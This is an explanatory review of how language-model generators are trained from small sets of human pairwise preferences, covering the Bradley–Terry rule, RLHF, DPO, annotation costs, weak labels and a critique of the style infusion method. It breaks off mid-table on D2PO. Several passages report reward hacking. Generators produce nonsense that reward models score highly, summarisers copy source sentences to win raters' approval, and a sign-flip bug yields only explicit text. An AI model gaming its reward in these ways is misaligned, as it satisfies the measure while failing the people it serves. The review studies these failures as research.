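# Training text generators from small sets of human pairwise preferences: augmentation with weak labels and its limits

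## What is a pairwise preference, and why are there so few of them?

A language model can write fluently but not in the way a particular group of readers likes. To change this, developers usually ask people which of two texts is better, either overall or for a stated quality such as persuasiveness. Each answer is a pairwise preference. Developers use these preferences to train the generator, the language model whose writing they want to shape. They often do this through a discriminator, a separate model that learns to predict which of two texts people prefer.

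Projects aimed at a single audience tend to start from a few thousand preferences, called the seed set. In *Audience-Centric Natural Language Generation via Style Infusion*, Moorjani, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) had 2,200 pairs of film quotations for generating memorable text and 16,000 pairs of arguments for generating persuasive text. They considered both sets far too small to train a large language model. The common remedy is to train a discriminator on the seed set and use it to label more text. How well this works depends partly on the preferences themselves and on how training uses them to change the model.

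### Comparing and scoring

A developer could ask readers for a mark out of ten instead. Moorjani and colleagues preferred comparisons because people are better at them, a claim that goes back to *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014). Shah's group ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 participants in each. They randomly assigned each participant either to give numbers, such as the share of a box that a circle fills, or to say which of two items had the larger number. To compare the two methods, the researchers converted the numerical answers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

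Direct comparison gave fewer errors and took less time than scoring in all seven tasks, but the margins varied widely. On distances between American cities, the error rate was 17% for comparers and 46% for scorers. In the task closest to judging prose, people judged product taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, and the error rates were 29% and 31%. (Taglines have no true score, so "error" here means the share of answers on which participants disagreed.) The difference in time was clearer, with a median of 251 seconds for comparers and 342 for scorers.

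A comparison also carries less information than a numerical score, at most one bit. Shah and colleagues estimated the underlying quantities from five workers at a time. Scoring had very slightly lower squared error than comparison when workers counted spelling mistakes, a task where the two methods had been about equally noisy. They advised collecting a few answers of each kind and measuring the noise before choosing a method.

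A more recent test on text gave a similar result, with small margins. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged news translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the choice alone scored 0.240 for English to German, against 0.235 for marking one text at a time. For Chinese to English it scored 0.238 against 0.218. Marking errors side by side did best in both directions (0.359 and 0.251), which suggests that seeing the two texts together helps more than the simplicity of the question. The study deliberately used translation systems of similar quality, which made the choices hard. Still, the choice alone cost about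 a third less than marking errors one text at a time, and for written text the lower price looks like a stronger argument for it than the gain in agreement. Comparison may help more with pictures. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging paintings agreed more when comparing than when scoring in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

The form of the question can also change the answer. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares ratings that annotators gave to two responses shown together with ratings of the same kind for responses shown alone. When converted into rankings, the two sets of ratings were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to people attending to different qualities of a response when they see it next to another.

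A pairwise preference records which response is better but not how much better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two models, one of which removes a dangerous medical error from one answer while the other polishes two harmless answers. Counting wins ranks the second model higher, by two to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training procedure that uses only such preferences can always select the model its developer would most prefer. They also asked annotators what they would pay for the better response, and the annotators reported that this made each judgement only 6–10% longer.

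Most projects nevertheless train only on which text was preferred, not on how strongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rating scales with five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and Anthropic used such a scale for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest stated preference and gave all the others equal weight.

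### From choices to scores

Some discriminators read both texts at once and output a verdict. Others give each text a score of its own, and researchers call a discriminator of this sort a reward model. To train one on comparisons they need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of texts A and B, then

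P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference in scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. With equal scores the prediction is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every text's score doesn't change the predictions.

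Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

loss = −log σ(s(preferred text) − s(rejected text))

averaged over all pairs. In the example, if the human judge chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the judge chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the resulting correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong. A confident prediction that contradicts the label therefore moves the model most, and the arithmetic is the same whether the label is right or wrong.

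Anthropic's researchers checked the rule against held-back data. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness judgements, the share of correct predictions rose with the score difference almost exactly along the logistic curve. The score difference therefore predicts choices well, but it does not measure how important an improvement is. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, nearly everyone will prefer a text once an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice has been removed, so Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements about the same difference in score.

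### From scores to a generator

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the reward model stands in for the human judges. The generator produces a text for a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update to the generator makes high-scoring texts more probable. This cycle repeats with fresh text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that generators trained without some restraint often end up producing nonsense that the reward model scores highly. The usual restraint is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which subtracts β × log(p/p₀) from each text's score, where p is the text's probability under the generator in training, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β is a number the developer picks. If β is 0.1 and a text has become twenty times as probable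 as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points. The average of log(p/p₀) over the generator's own output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It scores a text as β × log(p/p₀), where p is the probability the model now gives the text and p₀ is the probability it gave before training, and uses that score in the Bradley–Terry loss. Training then raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, compared with their starting values. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes this as treating preference learning as yes-or-no classification. With β at 0.1, a score difference of 1 requires the ratio between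 the two probabilities to grow about 22,000-fold. In a text of 300 words, a shift of about 3% at each word is enough, because the probability of a text is a product over all its words. The average loss can also hide prompts on which the model got worse. In one DPO run, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 examples outside the training data, and 27% of the prompts had a higher loss than at the start.

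### What a judgement costs, and how often people agree

Comparisons of short texts by ordinary crowdworkers are fairly cheap. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, paid a median of $21 an hour. It spent $3,000 on comparisons for 10,000 instructions and another $242 each time it tested a new model on 805 instructions. Both work out to about 30 cents per instruction, which at that wage pays for roughly 50 seconds of work if one person judges each pair. At this rate, Moorjani's 16,000 argument pairs would cost under $5,000.

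Preference sets stay small for more reasons than the price of a single judgement. Finding suitable judges takes work. The AlpacaFarm team started with 34 annotators and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. Long or specialized texts need experts, often several per pair. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used a pool of 16 experts to compare 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts on each pair, or over a thousand judgements per expert on average. The expense also recurs, because training changes the generator and its texts move away from those the reward model learned from. Casper and colleagues describe the usual remedy as collecting fresh labels from people.

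Several opinions per pair are useful because people often disagree. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time. The experts on research reports agreed on 71.4% of judgements and were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts, which are presumably closer to style.

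Disagreement between people affects how researchers should read a discriminator's held-out accuracy, the standard measure, which is the share of unseen human-labelled pairs on which it picks the preferred text. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound on this accuracy, and its own system reaches 65.7%. That bound holds only if people split evenly on the pairs they dispute, so an agreement rate is a loose guide to how high held-out accuracy can go. If every expert instead had the same modest chance of departing from a shared opinion, 71.4% agreement between two experts would mean that each follows the shared opinion about 83% of the time. A model that had learned the shared opinion would match a single expert just as often.

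### One audience's judgements and another's

A developer with too few preferences might use one of the large public sets. Many of these come from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. Driss, Frick and colleagues trained on 155,577 Arena votes in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026). *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) draws on another widely used set, which contains 64,832 judgements of summaries.

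| What people compared | Pairs or judgements | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Film quotations, for memorability | 2,200 | Moorjani and colleagues |
| Research reports | 5,651 (three experts each) | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
| Responses to instructions | about 10,000 | *AlpacaFarm* |
| Arguments, for persuasiveness | 16,000 | Moorjani and colleagues |
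| Summaries | 64,832 | *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| Chatbot answers on Arena | 155,577 | Driss and colleagues |
| Assistant responses, for helpfulness or harm | about 162,000 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |

Companies use even larger datasets. Shen and colleagues mention that the work on Meta's Llama 2 used 2.9 million examples, and its reward model was still improving at that size.

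The big datasets record general preferences about chatbot answers, however, and can come from few people. About 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data. Moorjani and colleagues argue that qualities such as persuasiveness and memorability can only be defined relative to an audience. An informal style, for example, is less persuasive in a formal setting. Anthropic's figures give this some support, since its researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, well below the rate among OpenAI's contractors. But the tasks differed, and the Anthropic team had not screened its workers for agreement, so differences between researchers and crowdworkers may account for only part of the gap.

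The evidence is firmer that size does not make up for a poor match in subject matter. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four public sets and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF, a set about safety, gave better results than training on 140,000 pairs from Anthropic's collection. A large pool also shrinks quickly once a developer filters it for a purpose. Driss and colleagues used a curated set of Arena preferences on sophisticated, specialist prompts that held 3,547 pairs, about the size of a seed set.

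### Weak labels and the errors in them

A weak label is a preference label that comes from a model or a rule instead of a person, and it may be wrong. Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, choose between the answers in every pair that Arena visitors had judged. Even a crude rule such as "prefer the shorter text" produces weak labels. A discriminator trained on a seed set can produce them for any pair of texts a developer collects, at almost no cost per label.

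Errors in preference labels can be random or systematic. A random error flips a label by chance, whatever the texts contain. Shen and colleagues simulate this by swapping the preferred and rejected texts in a fixed share of pairs. A systematic error follows some feature of the text, such as its length. Human labels contain systematic errors too. Anthropic had told its crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, yet they often preferred answers with web links that did not work, presumably because a link makes an answer look well sourced and few people click on it. Random flips don't push a discriminator's scores in a consistent direction, but a discriminator trained on these workers' choices can learn to reward such links, and more labels from the same workers would only reinforce the error.

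Some apparent errors are real preferences. Casper and colleagues observe that RLHF methods usually treat differences between evaluators as noise. When two audiences want different things, these methods therefore favor the majority and treat the smaller audience's consistent preferences as errors.

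## How did the style infusion system stretch a few thousand judgements?

Moorjani and colleagues trained a discriminator on the seed set and used it to pick extra training sentences from news articles. They then trained a generator on the human and machine-made pairs together, with the same discriminator rating its output. They did this once for persuasive arguments and once for memorable lines. The generator was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in a version with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). That is tiny by current standards, so the paper's method is more useful today than its scores.

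### Where the labels came from

The argument labels came from direct comparisons in Habernal and Gurevych (2016), *Which argument is more convincing?* The researchers took comments of 10 to 110 words from two debating websites, covering 16 debates such as whether to ban plastic water bottles and whether schools should require physical education. They paired only comments on the same side of a debate, so that a worker's own opinion would matter less. Five workers on Mechanical Turk judged each of 16,927 pairs. They chose the more convincing comment or called the two equal, and wrote a short reason. A statistical model then estimated how reliable each worker was and inferred the most likely label for each pair. After the researchers dropped the least certain 5%, 16,081 pairs remained. The effort cost $5,520, or about 33 cents a pair.

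The final set has many pairs but only 1,052 different comments, each of which appears in about 30 pairs. Habernal and Gurevych drew 25 to 35 comments for each side of each debate and paired every comment with every other, so n comments made n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each comment has at most 110 words, so the whole set has under 116,000, about as many as a long novel. A discriminator can learn a good deal from so many comparisons, but a generator that learns by imitating the better texts has few examples to work from.

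One pair in five, 3,289 in all, is labelled "equal". Habernal and Gurevych also made a stricter set of 11,650 pairs by removing the ties and about 1,100 pairs that contradicted the others, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Moorjani and colleagues describe a set of about 16,000 pairs and a discriminator that can only choose one text or the other, but they do not explain how they handled the ties. If they had assigned winners to the ties at random, even a perfect discriminator would have reached only about 90% accuracy. Theirs reached 89%, so they probably dropped the ties or labelled them by a consistent rule.

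The film quotations were labelled differently, without anyone comparing the two lines in a pair. In *You had me at hello*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012) started from the scripts of about 1,000 films and lists of memorable quotes compiled by IMDb users. For each listed quote of one sentence, they looked for an unlisted line by the same character, with the same number of words, as close as possible in the script. They labelled the listed line as memorable and the other as not memorable. This gave about 2,200 pairs, whose labels are closer to weak labels than to pairwise preferences, because an unlisted line may also be quotable and users may have listed a line for its scene rather than its wording.

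The researchers tested whether readers could recover the labels from the words alone. Six people each saw 11 or 12 pairs from films they had not watched, and they picked the listed line 78% of the time on average, with individual results from 58% to 100%. About 11,300 visitors later took an online version of the test and averaged 72%. The wording clearly matters, but readers chose against the label roughly a quarter of the time.

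Style infusion was meant to capture the taste of a particular audience, but neither dataset records that. Habernal and Gurevych told their workers to be objective and set aside their own positions, and anyone who likes films can use IMDb. The experiments therefore tested whether the method can learn a general preference from little data, not whether it can learn how one group's tastes differ from another's.

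### How accurate was the discriminator?

The discriminator was a version of BERT, a Google model for analysing text, with 110 million parameters. It takes both texts together as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where a number above 0.5 means that the first text is rated better. It reached 89% accuracy on arguments and 80% on quotations. Moorjani and colleagues also tried a version that processes each text separately before comparing them, which reached 83% and 77%. Unlike a reward model, the discriminator can produce inconsistent rankings, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

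The 89% comes from five-fold cross-validation, in which researchers split the pairs into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth and repeat until each part has served as the test. This test is easy for arguments because each comment occurs in about 30 pairs. Nearly every comment in the test part also appears in the training parts, so a discriminator can do well by memorizing which comments usually win. The team therefore trained a new discriminator without two of the topics and tested it on those. It got 87% right, which suggests that it had learned something more general than which comments usually win.

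Habernal and Gurevych's best system in 2016 got 78% on unseen topics, using the stricter set of pairs and a classifier with about 64,000 text features. The 87% comes from only two topics, and the 2016 system's accuracy ranged from 66% to 90% depending on the topic, so the choice of topics could move the 87% by several points. Habernal and Gurevych put human performance at 93.5% by checking the most reliable worker on each pair against the final label. This method is generous because that worker's own vote had helped decide the label.

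The discriminator's 80% on quotations is above both human results, 72% and 78%. But it had trained on well over a thousand examples of what IMDb users list, while the people were guessing from their own sense of what is memorable, so the higher score does not mean that it understood memorable language better than they did. It may have picked up IMDb users' habits along with the qualities that make a line stick. Moorjani and colleagues say they repeated the quotation test on unseen material but give no figure.

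### Picking sentences from the news

The team took more text from over 300,000 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. They used an existing model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to convert every sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar lists. For each news sentence, they found the k seed sentences with the most similar lists, paired it with each one, and ran the discriminator on the pairs. If the news sentence beat at least one of the seed sentences, they added the pair to the training data with the news sentence as the preferred text.

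Requiring a sentence to win only one comparison is lenient. Suppose that the discriminator is right on 80% of pairs, as it was on quotations, that its errors are independent, and that k is 5. (Moorjani and colleagues do not report the k they used.) A news sentence that is truly worse than all five of its neighbours will lose every comparison with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it has a 67% chance of winning at least one by mistake and entering the training data. At the 89% accuracy the discriminator had on arguments, that chance is still 44%. A larger k lets in more of these sentences, because every extra comparison is another chance for a mistake. With k at 10 and 80% accuracy, 89% of them get in.

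A stricter rule would require the news sentence to beat all five neighbours. The bad sentence then gets in with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, but many good sentences fail too. One that is truly better than all five neighbours wins every comparison only 33% of the time. How much this matters depends on how many news sentences are any good. Imagine 1,000 of them, of which 100 are better than all their neighbours and 900 are worse than all of them:

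| Wins required, out of 5 | Good sentences kept, of 100 | Bad sentences kept, of 900 | Share of kept sentences that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100 | 605 | 14% |
| At least 3 | 94 | 52 | 64% |
| All 5 | 33 | fewer than 1 | 99% |

The team had hundreds of thousands of articles to draw on, so it could have discarded two thirds of the good sentences and still had enough. The strict rule or a majority rule seems better on these assumptions.

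However, the assumption of independent errors overstates how well the strict rule works. All five comparisons involve the same news sentence, so if the discriminator overrates it for some feature, such as an official tone or a number, the sentence will probably win all five. In the extreme case, where the five errors always occur together, a bad sentence gets in 20% of the time under any of the three rules. The true figure is presumably between 20% and 67% for the lenient rule and between 0.03% and 20% for the strict one. Even these ranges assume that the discriminator is 80% accurate, a figure that comes from film dialogue. Nobody labelled any pairs that included news sentences, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

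The lenient rule also has some merit, because a dull news sentence can be better than a duller web comment. The label on that pair is then correct even if the sentence is worse than the other four neighbours. A correct label is enough for a method such as DPO, which learns from the difference between two texts. But the style infusion system learns mostly by copying the preferred text, so that text should be good in its own right.

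### Two losses and a sliding weight

Moorjani and colleagues trained GPT-2 with two losses at once. The prompt was the debate question for an argument and the preceding sentence for a film quotation. One of these losses, the reconstruction loss, is the average of −log p over the words of the preferred text, where p is the probability the generator assigns to each word. Minimizing it trains the generator to reproduce that text, much as ordinary language-model training does. This loss does not use the rejected text.

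For the discriminator loss, the generator writes its own text and the discriminator compares it with the preferred human one. The result serves as a reward. Such rewards are noisy, so a small extra layer learns to predict them from the generator's internal state, and its prediction serves as a baseline. In the standard technique, a text becomes more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. The loss as the paper prints it is

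discriminator loss = D(preferred text, generated text) − average of (baseline × log p)

where D is the discriminator's output and p is now the probability of each word in the generated text. This does not match the standard technique, because the baseline stands in a separate term instead of being a deduction from the reward. Anyone who wants to rebuild the system should check the formula against the published code.

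Too much pressure from the discriminator hurt fluency, so the team combined the losses with a weight that changes from pair to pair:

total loss = C × discriminator loss + (1 − C) × reconstruction loss, with C = β(1 − α)

Here α is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the preferred text beats the rejected one. The developer sets β, which caps the weight of the discriminator loss and is unrelated to the β in DPO. If β is 0.5 and α is 0.9, C is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, so 95% of the weight goes to reproducing the preferred text. If α is 0.6, C is 0.2 and that share falls to 80%. Moorjani and colleagues reason that the generator should copy a clear winner but learn more from the discriminator when the winner is doubtful, because a doubtful winner is a weak example.

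In practice, this formula treats news pairs and human pairs differently, which the paper does not discuss. A news pair enters the training data only if the discriminator ranks the news sentence higher, so its α is always above 0.5. With β at 0.5, C is then always below 0.25, and at least three quarters of the weight on every news pair goes to copying the news sentence. On a human pair, α falls below 0.5 when the discriminator disagrees with the human label. If α is 0.1, C rises to 0.45. The discriminator therefore has the most influence on the pairs where it contradicts the human label. This helps if the label was a mistake and hurts if the discriminator is wrong, but the formula treats both cases the same way.

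The team tried several weights on the discriminator loss, which changed the generated text. With a fixed weight of 0.9 on a simpler form of the loss, the generator produced the argument that schools should teach physical education "because it's a good thing". With a fixed weight of 0.1, it produced the argument that the subject builds good habits and teaches teamwork. The discriminator may have scored very short answers highly, since the team's analysis found that shorter arguments tended to win in the seed set.

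With the sliding weight, the low setting did badly instead. At β = 0.1 the generator repeated itself, once calling Internet Explorer "far inferior to Internet Explorer", while 0.5 and 1.0 gave cleaner sentences. This is compatible with the fixed-weight result. If α is 0.9, a β of 1.0 gives the discriminator loss a weight of 0.1, the same as the fixed weight that worked well, and a β of 0.1 gives it only 0.01. A small but not negligible weight on the discriminator loss seems to have worked best, though the only evidence for this is a few sample texts.

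### What improved

The paper's main automatic measure is ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a generated text shares with a human-written one. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and higher scores are better. The team also devised a second measure, feature agreement. They estimated how strongly each of several dozen text features, such as readability and the share of pronouns, was associated with winning a comparison in the seed set. They then checked whether the trained generators had shifted these features in the winning direction, giving more weight to those with stronger associations.

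| Generator | ROUGE-1, arguments | ROUGE-1, quotations | Feature agreement, arguments | Feature agreement, quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 as released | 0.186 | 0.150 | 29.5% | 40.7% |
| Trained on the seed set only | 0.247 | 0.158 | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| Trained with news pairs added | 0.299 | 0.274 | 44.0% | 51.3% |
| News pairs and discriminator loss, β = 0.1 | 0.304 | 0.274 | 43.6% | 48.7% |
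| The same, β = 0.5 | 0.317 | 0.272 | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| The same, β = 0.8 | 0.287 | 0.281 | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| The same, β = 1.0 | 0.293 | 0.274 | 50.2% | 55.6% |

On ROUGE-1, the news pairs account for about three quarters of the gain from the seed-only generator to the best full system on arguments, and for 94% of it on quotations. The discriminator loss adds little and sometimes lowers the score. On arguments, two of its four settings scored lower than the news pairs alone, and on quotations so did β = 0.5, the setting the team used for its examples, though only slightly. The discriminator loss helps more on arguments when measured by ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words. That score rises from 0.106 with the seed set to 0.185 with news pairs and 0.230 with the discriminator loss added at β = 0.5.

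Adding news sentences made the model's output share more words with film dialogue, and the reason is not obvious. Moorjani and colleagues attribute the gain to greater breadth of knowledge, but shorter output may be a simpler explanation. GPT-2's output tends to be rambling and repetitive, and the team's significance tests show that adding news pairs made it much shorter on both tasks. Training on the seed set alone had lengthened the arguments and left the quotations about the same length.

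ROUGE usually balances the share of the human text's words that appear in the model's output against the share of the output's words that appear in the human text. Suppose the human line has 8 words. A rambling 100-word output with 4 of them scores 0.07, while an 8-word output with only 2 scores 0.25. A generator could therefore raise its score a lot just by stopping earlier. Length can't fully explain the scores for arguments, because the system with β at 0.1 wrote texts about as long as the original GPT-2's and still scored 0.304.

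The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the weak labels. The team did not train a generator on news sentences picked at random, or picked for similarity to the seed set without using the discriminator's labels. Such sentences might have raised ROUGE just as much. The results therefore show that adding news text helped on this measure, but not whether selecting sentences with the discriminator contributed to the gain.

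The results were less encouraging on BERTScore, another measure of relevance, which compares the meaning of words in context instead of counting exact matches. On quotations, the seed-only generator scored highest, at 88.9, against 87.2 with news pairs and 83.9 for the full system at β = 0.5. On arguments, adding news pairs lowered the score slightly, from 87.2 to 86.9, and the full system raised it to 89.6. But GPT-2 without any further training scored 89.3, so these differences are hard to interpret.

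ROUGE and BERTScore measure whether a text stays on topic, and the team says that a relevant text need not be persuasive. Feature agreement comes closer to measuring style, and on this metric the discriminator helped more than the news pairs, the reverse of the pattern on ROUGE and BERTScore. News pairs added 3 points on arguments and 5 on quotations, and the best setting of the discriminator loss added a further 6 and 11. So the generator seems to have learned something about the preferred texts from the discriminator that it did not learn from copying. The gain depends heavily on β, though. On quotations, two of the four settings did worse than the news pairs alone, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much of this is chance.

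The features are questionable guides to quality. Two of them, speed and volume, measure how quickly a text moves between meanings and how wide a range of meanings it covers. When asked why gaming is good for children, the generator trained on news pairs without the discriminator loss drifted into discussing whether e-sports should be a spectator sport. This answer scored slightly higher on both features than the full system's more relevant one. In the same analysis, misspelled words were also associated with winning arguments.

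The results for length are stranger. The analysis found that shorter arguments win more often, yet when Habernal and Gurevych read 200 of their workers' reasons, people had often praised examples, facts and cited sources, which make an argument longer. The analysis also found a strong advantage for short quotations. But Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had matched the two lines of every pair on their number of words, so only the length of the words could vary, and they had found that the memorable lines use words with more syllables. The later analysis may contain an error, and length was one of the features on which the trained generators appeared to do best.

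The sample texts still suggest real progress. Given the opening "When solving problems, dig", the original GPT-2 repeated a phrase about digging a hole in the ground, while the full system continued "deeper than a grave". For "The more you", the generator trained with news pairs alone wrote "The more you smoke, the more you will smoke", and the full system wrote "The more you learn, the more you see." But Moorjani and colleagues chose which examples to print, and they did not ask people to compare their systems' outputs. One of the more impressive arguments, that producing plastic takes up to 47 million gallons of oil a year, may also owe less to style than it seems, because the seed set includes a debate on the ban on plastic water bottles and the generator could have copied the figure from a comment.

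Moorjani and colleagues list several limits of their work. They removed some of the repetition from the output after generation, and the system still had trouble with topics far from its training data. Their hardware could not handle long texts, although persuasiveness often depends on how whole paragraphs fit together. They also found it difficult to compare their system fairly with earlier methods, because most of those rewrite existing text in a new style instead of writing freely. The one outside method in their tables, a stylish headline generator that they adapted, had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.258 on arguments and 0.254 on quotations, lower than those of the generators trained on news pairs.

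### Why the team left the discriminator alone

The system used the weak labels only to train the generator. Moorjani and colleagues call their set-up adversarial, which usually means that the generator and discriminator train against each other, but they trained the discriminator on the seed set and then froze it. They had considered retraining it on the news pairs alongside the generator because there was so little human data. They decided against this because they felt that "the weak labels would dilute the learned trends in the discriminator", but added that trying it might be interesting.

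The worry about dilution in this line of work comes from that remark, which rests on judgement alone. The paper contains no run with a retrained discriminator. The instructions that accompany the code, CrowdDynamicsLab's *Style Infusion*, are more definite and tell users not to train the discriminator on augmented data because "it will decrease the quality of the discriminator", but they include no measurements either.

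The worry is reasonable. The paper does not report how many news pairs the system added, but if they outnumbered human pairs by ten to one, human labels would make up only 9% of the training data. The other 91% would be the discriminator's own labels, including its mistakes, and would add no new information about what people prefer. Researchers have since tested this kind of retraining on other tasks and found reasons for both optimism and concern.

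These weak labels have a more specific defect than dilution. The selection rule keeps a pair only if the news sentence wins, so in every added pair the preferred text is a news sentence and the rejected one is a web comment or a film line. A discriminator could fit all of these pairs perfectly by learning that news prose is better, and learn nothing about persuasion or memorability. Its errors would then be systematic rather than random. A fair test of retraining would also need pairs in which the seed sentence wins. These would have been easy to collect, since the discriminator had already compared every news sentence with its k neighbours.

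Keeping the discriminator fixed protected it from this risk but did not protect the generator, which still trained on pairs in which the news sentence always won, with most of the weight on copying that sentence. The same discriminator picked the pairs, weighted each one and rated the generator's output, so a mistaken preference for some feature of news prose could influence the generator at all three points.

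## What if weak labels train the generator but not the discriminator?

Style infusion is one example of a more general approach, in which people's choices train the discriminator and the discriminator's judgements of new text train the generator. Weak labels then don't dilute what the discriminator learned from people, but the generator still learns from the discriminator's mistakes. A discriminator that is right on 80% of pairs will mislabel about 12,800 out of 64,000, and these errors stay in the generator's training data unless people check some of the new text. The approach can still help if judging a text is easier to learn than writing one.

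### Five thousand choices about style

OpenAI used this division of labour several years before style infusion. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books. One generator was meant to produce "positive and happy" continuations and another "vividly descriptive" ones. Contractors read a passage with four possible continuations, each about a sentence long, and picked the best.

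The reward model learned from these choices through an extension of the Bradley–Terry rule, in which the probability of picking text A is e^s(A) divided by the sum of e^s over all four texts, where s is a text's score. If A scores 2 and the others score 1, the predicted probability of picking A is about 48%. Each choice gives three pairwise preferences, one for the winner over each other text, so 5,000 choices give 15,000 preferences, though these are not independent.

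The reward model then scored two million continuations during the generator's training, or 400 for every human choice. A penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the text coherent. Three contractors judged continuations of each of 1,024 new passages, and the team took the majority view. With 5,000 choices, the trained generator beat the original 88% of the time on sentiment and 86% on descriptiveness. On sentiment, it also beat a generator trained with a classifier built from Amazon reviews 77% of the time, so a few thousand labels for the right task worked better than a ready-made classifier for a similar one.

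More labels hardly helped. Generators trained on 20,000 choices beat those trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time on sentiment and 53% on descriptiveness. Collecting labels on the generator's text as it changed, instead of only on the original model's text, also made almost no difference. These results are encouraging for small seed sets, especially since two contractors picked the same happy continuation only 38% of the time, against 25% by chance. However, contractors from the same company supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the test shows that the generator matched these contractors' taste but is weak evidence that it would match anyone else's.

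The same method went wrong on summaries, even with 60,000 choices. The generators learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Contractors still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news. The researchers had told them to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some contractors looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy. Keeping weak labels away from the discriminator does not protect against this kind of error, because the error came from the human labels.

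For summaries, collecting labels during training did seem to help. Generators trained with 60,000 such labels beat those trained with 60,000 labels on the original model's text about 65% of the time, though the researchers considered the human comparisons noisy. Collecting labels this way also made quality control harder, because a careless worker's labels might already have trained the reward model by the time the team identified the worker. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches by labeling some text, training the reward model, freezing it while the generator trains, and then labeling text from the new generator.

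They also tried and failed to combine the generator and the reward model in a single network. The generator needed millions of examples, but the reward model had at most 60,000, so keeping the network good at both jobs meant repeating the human labels many times, and it overfitted to them. A bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty also showed how directly the reward shapes the generator's output. Contractors had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the generator learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

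### Retraining the discriminator along the way

D2PO, short for discriminator-guided DPO, turns the batch idea into a repeating cycle. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, first train a generator and a separate reward model on 1,600 labelled pairs of older text. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The current generator writes pairs of texts, and the annotator labels a few of them.
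2. The new labels update the reward model. They also update the generator, through DPO.
3. The reward model labels a much larger number of new pairs from the generator.
4. These weak labels update the generator, again through DPO.

Only the annotator's labels train the reward model. In one experiment, each round used 2 of these labels and 32 weak ones. Singhal and colleagues used no human annotators. They ran four tasks in which a program could calculate the score of any text exactly, and two chat experiments in which an existing AI model supplied the labels.

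Before testing the full cycle, they checked whether a discriminator helps at all by comparing two systems given the same 50,000 correct labels. One trained the generator directly on the labels with DPO. The other trained a reward model on them, froze it, and used it to label new text from the generator.

| Task | What earns a high score | DPO on the labels directly | Fixed reward model labels new text |
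|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | Many different nouns | 12 | 33.2 |
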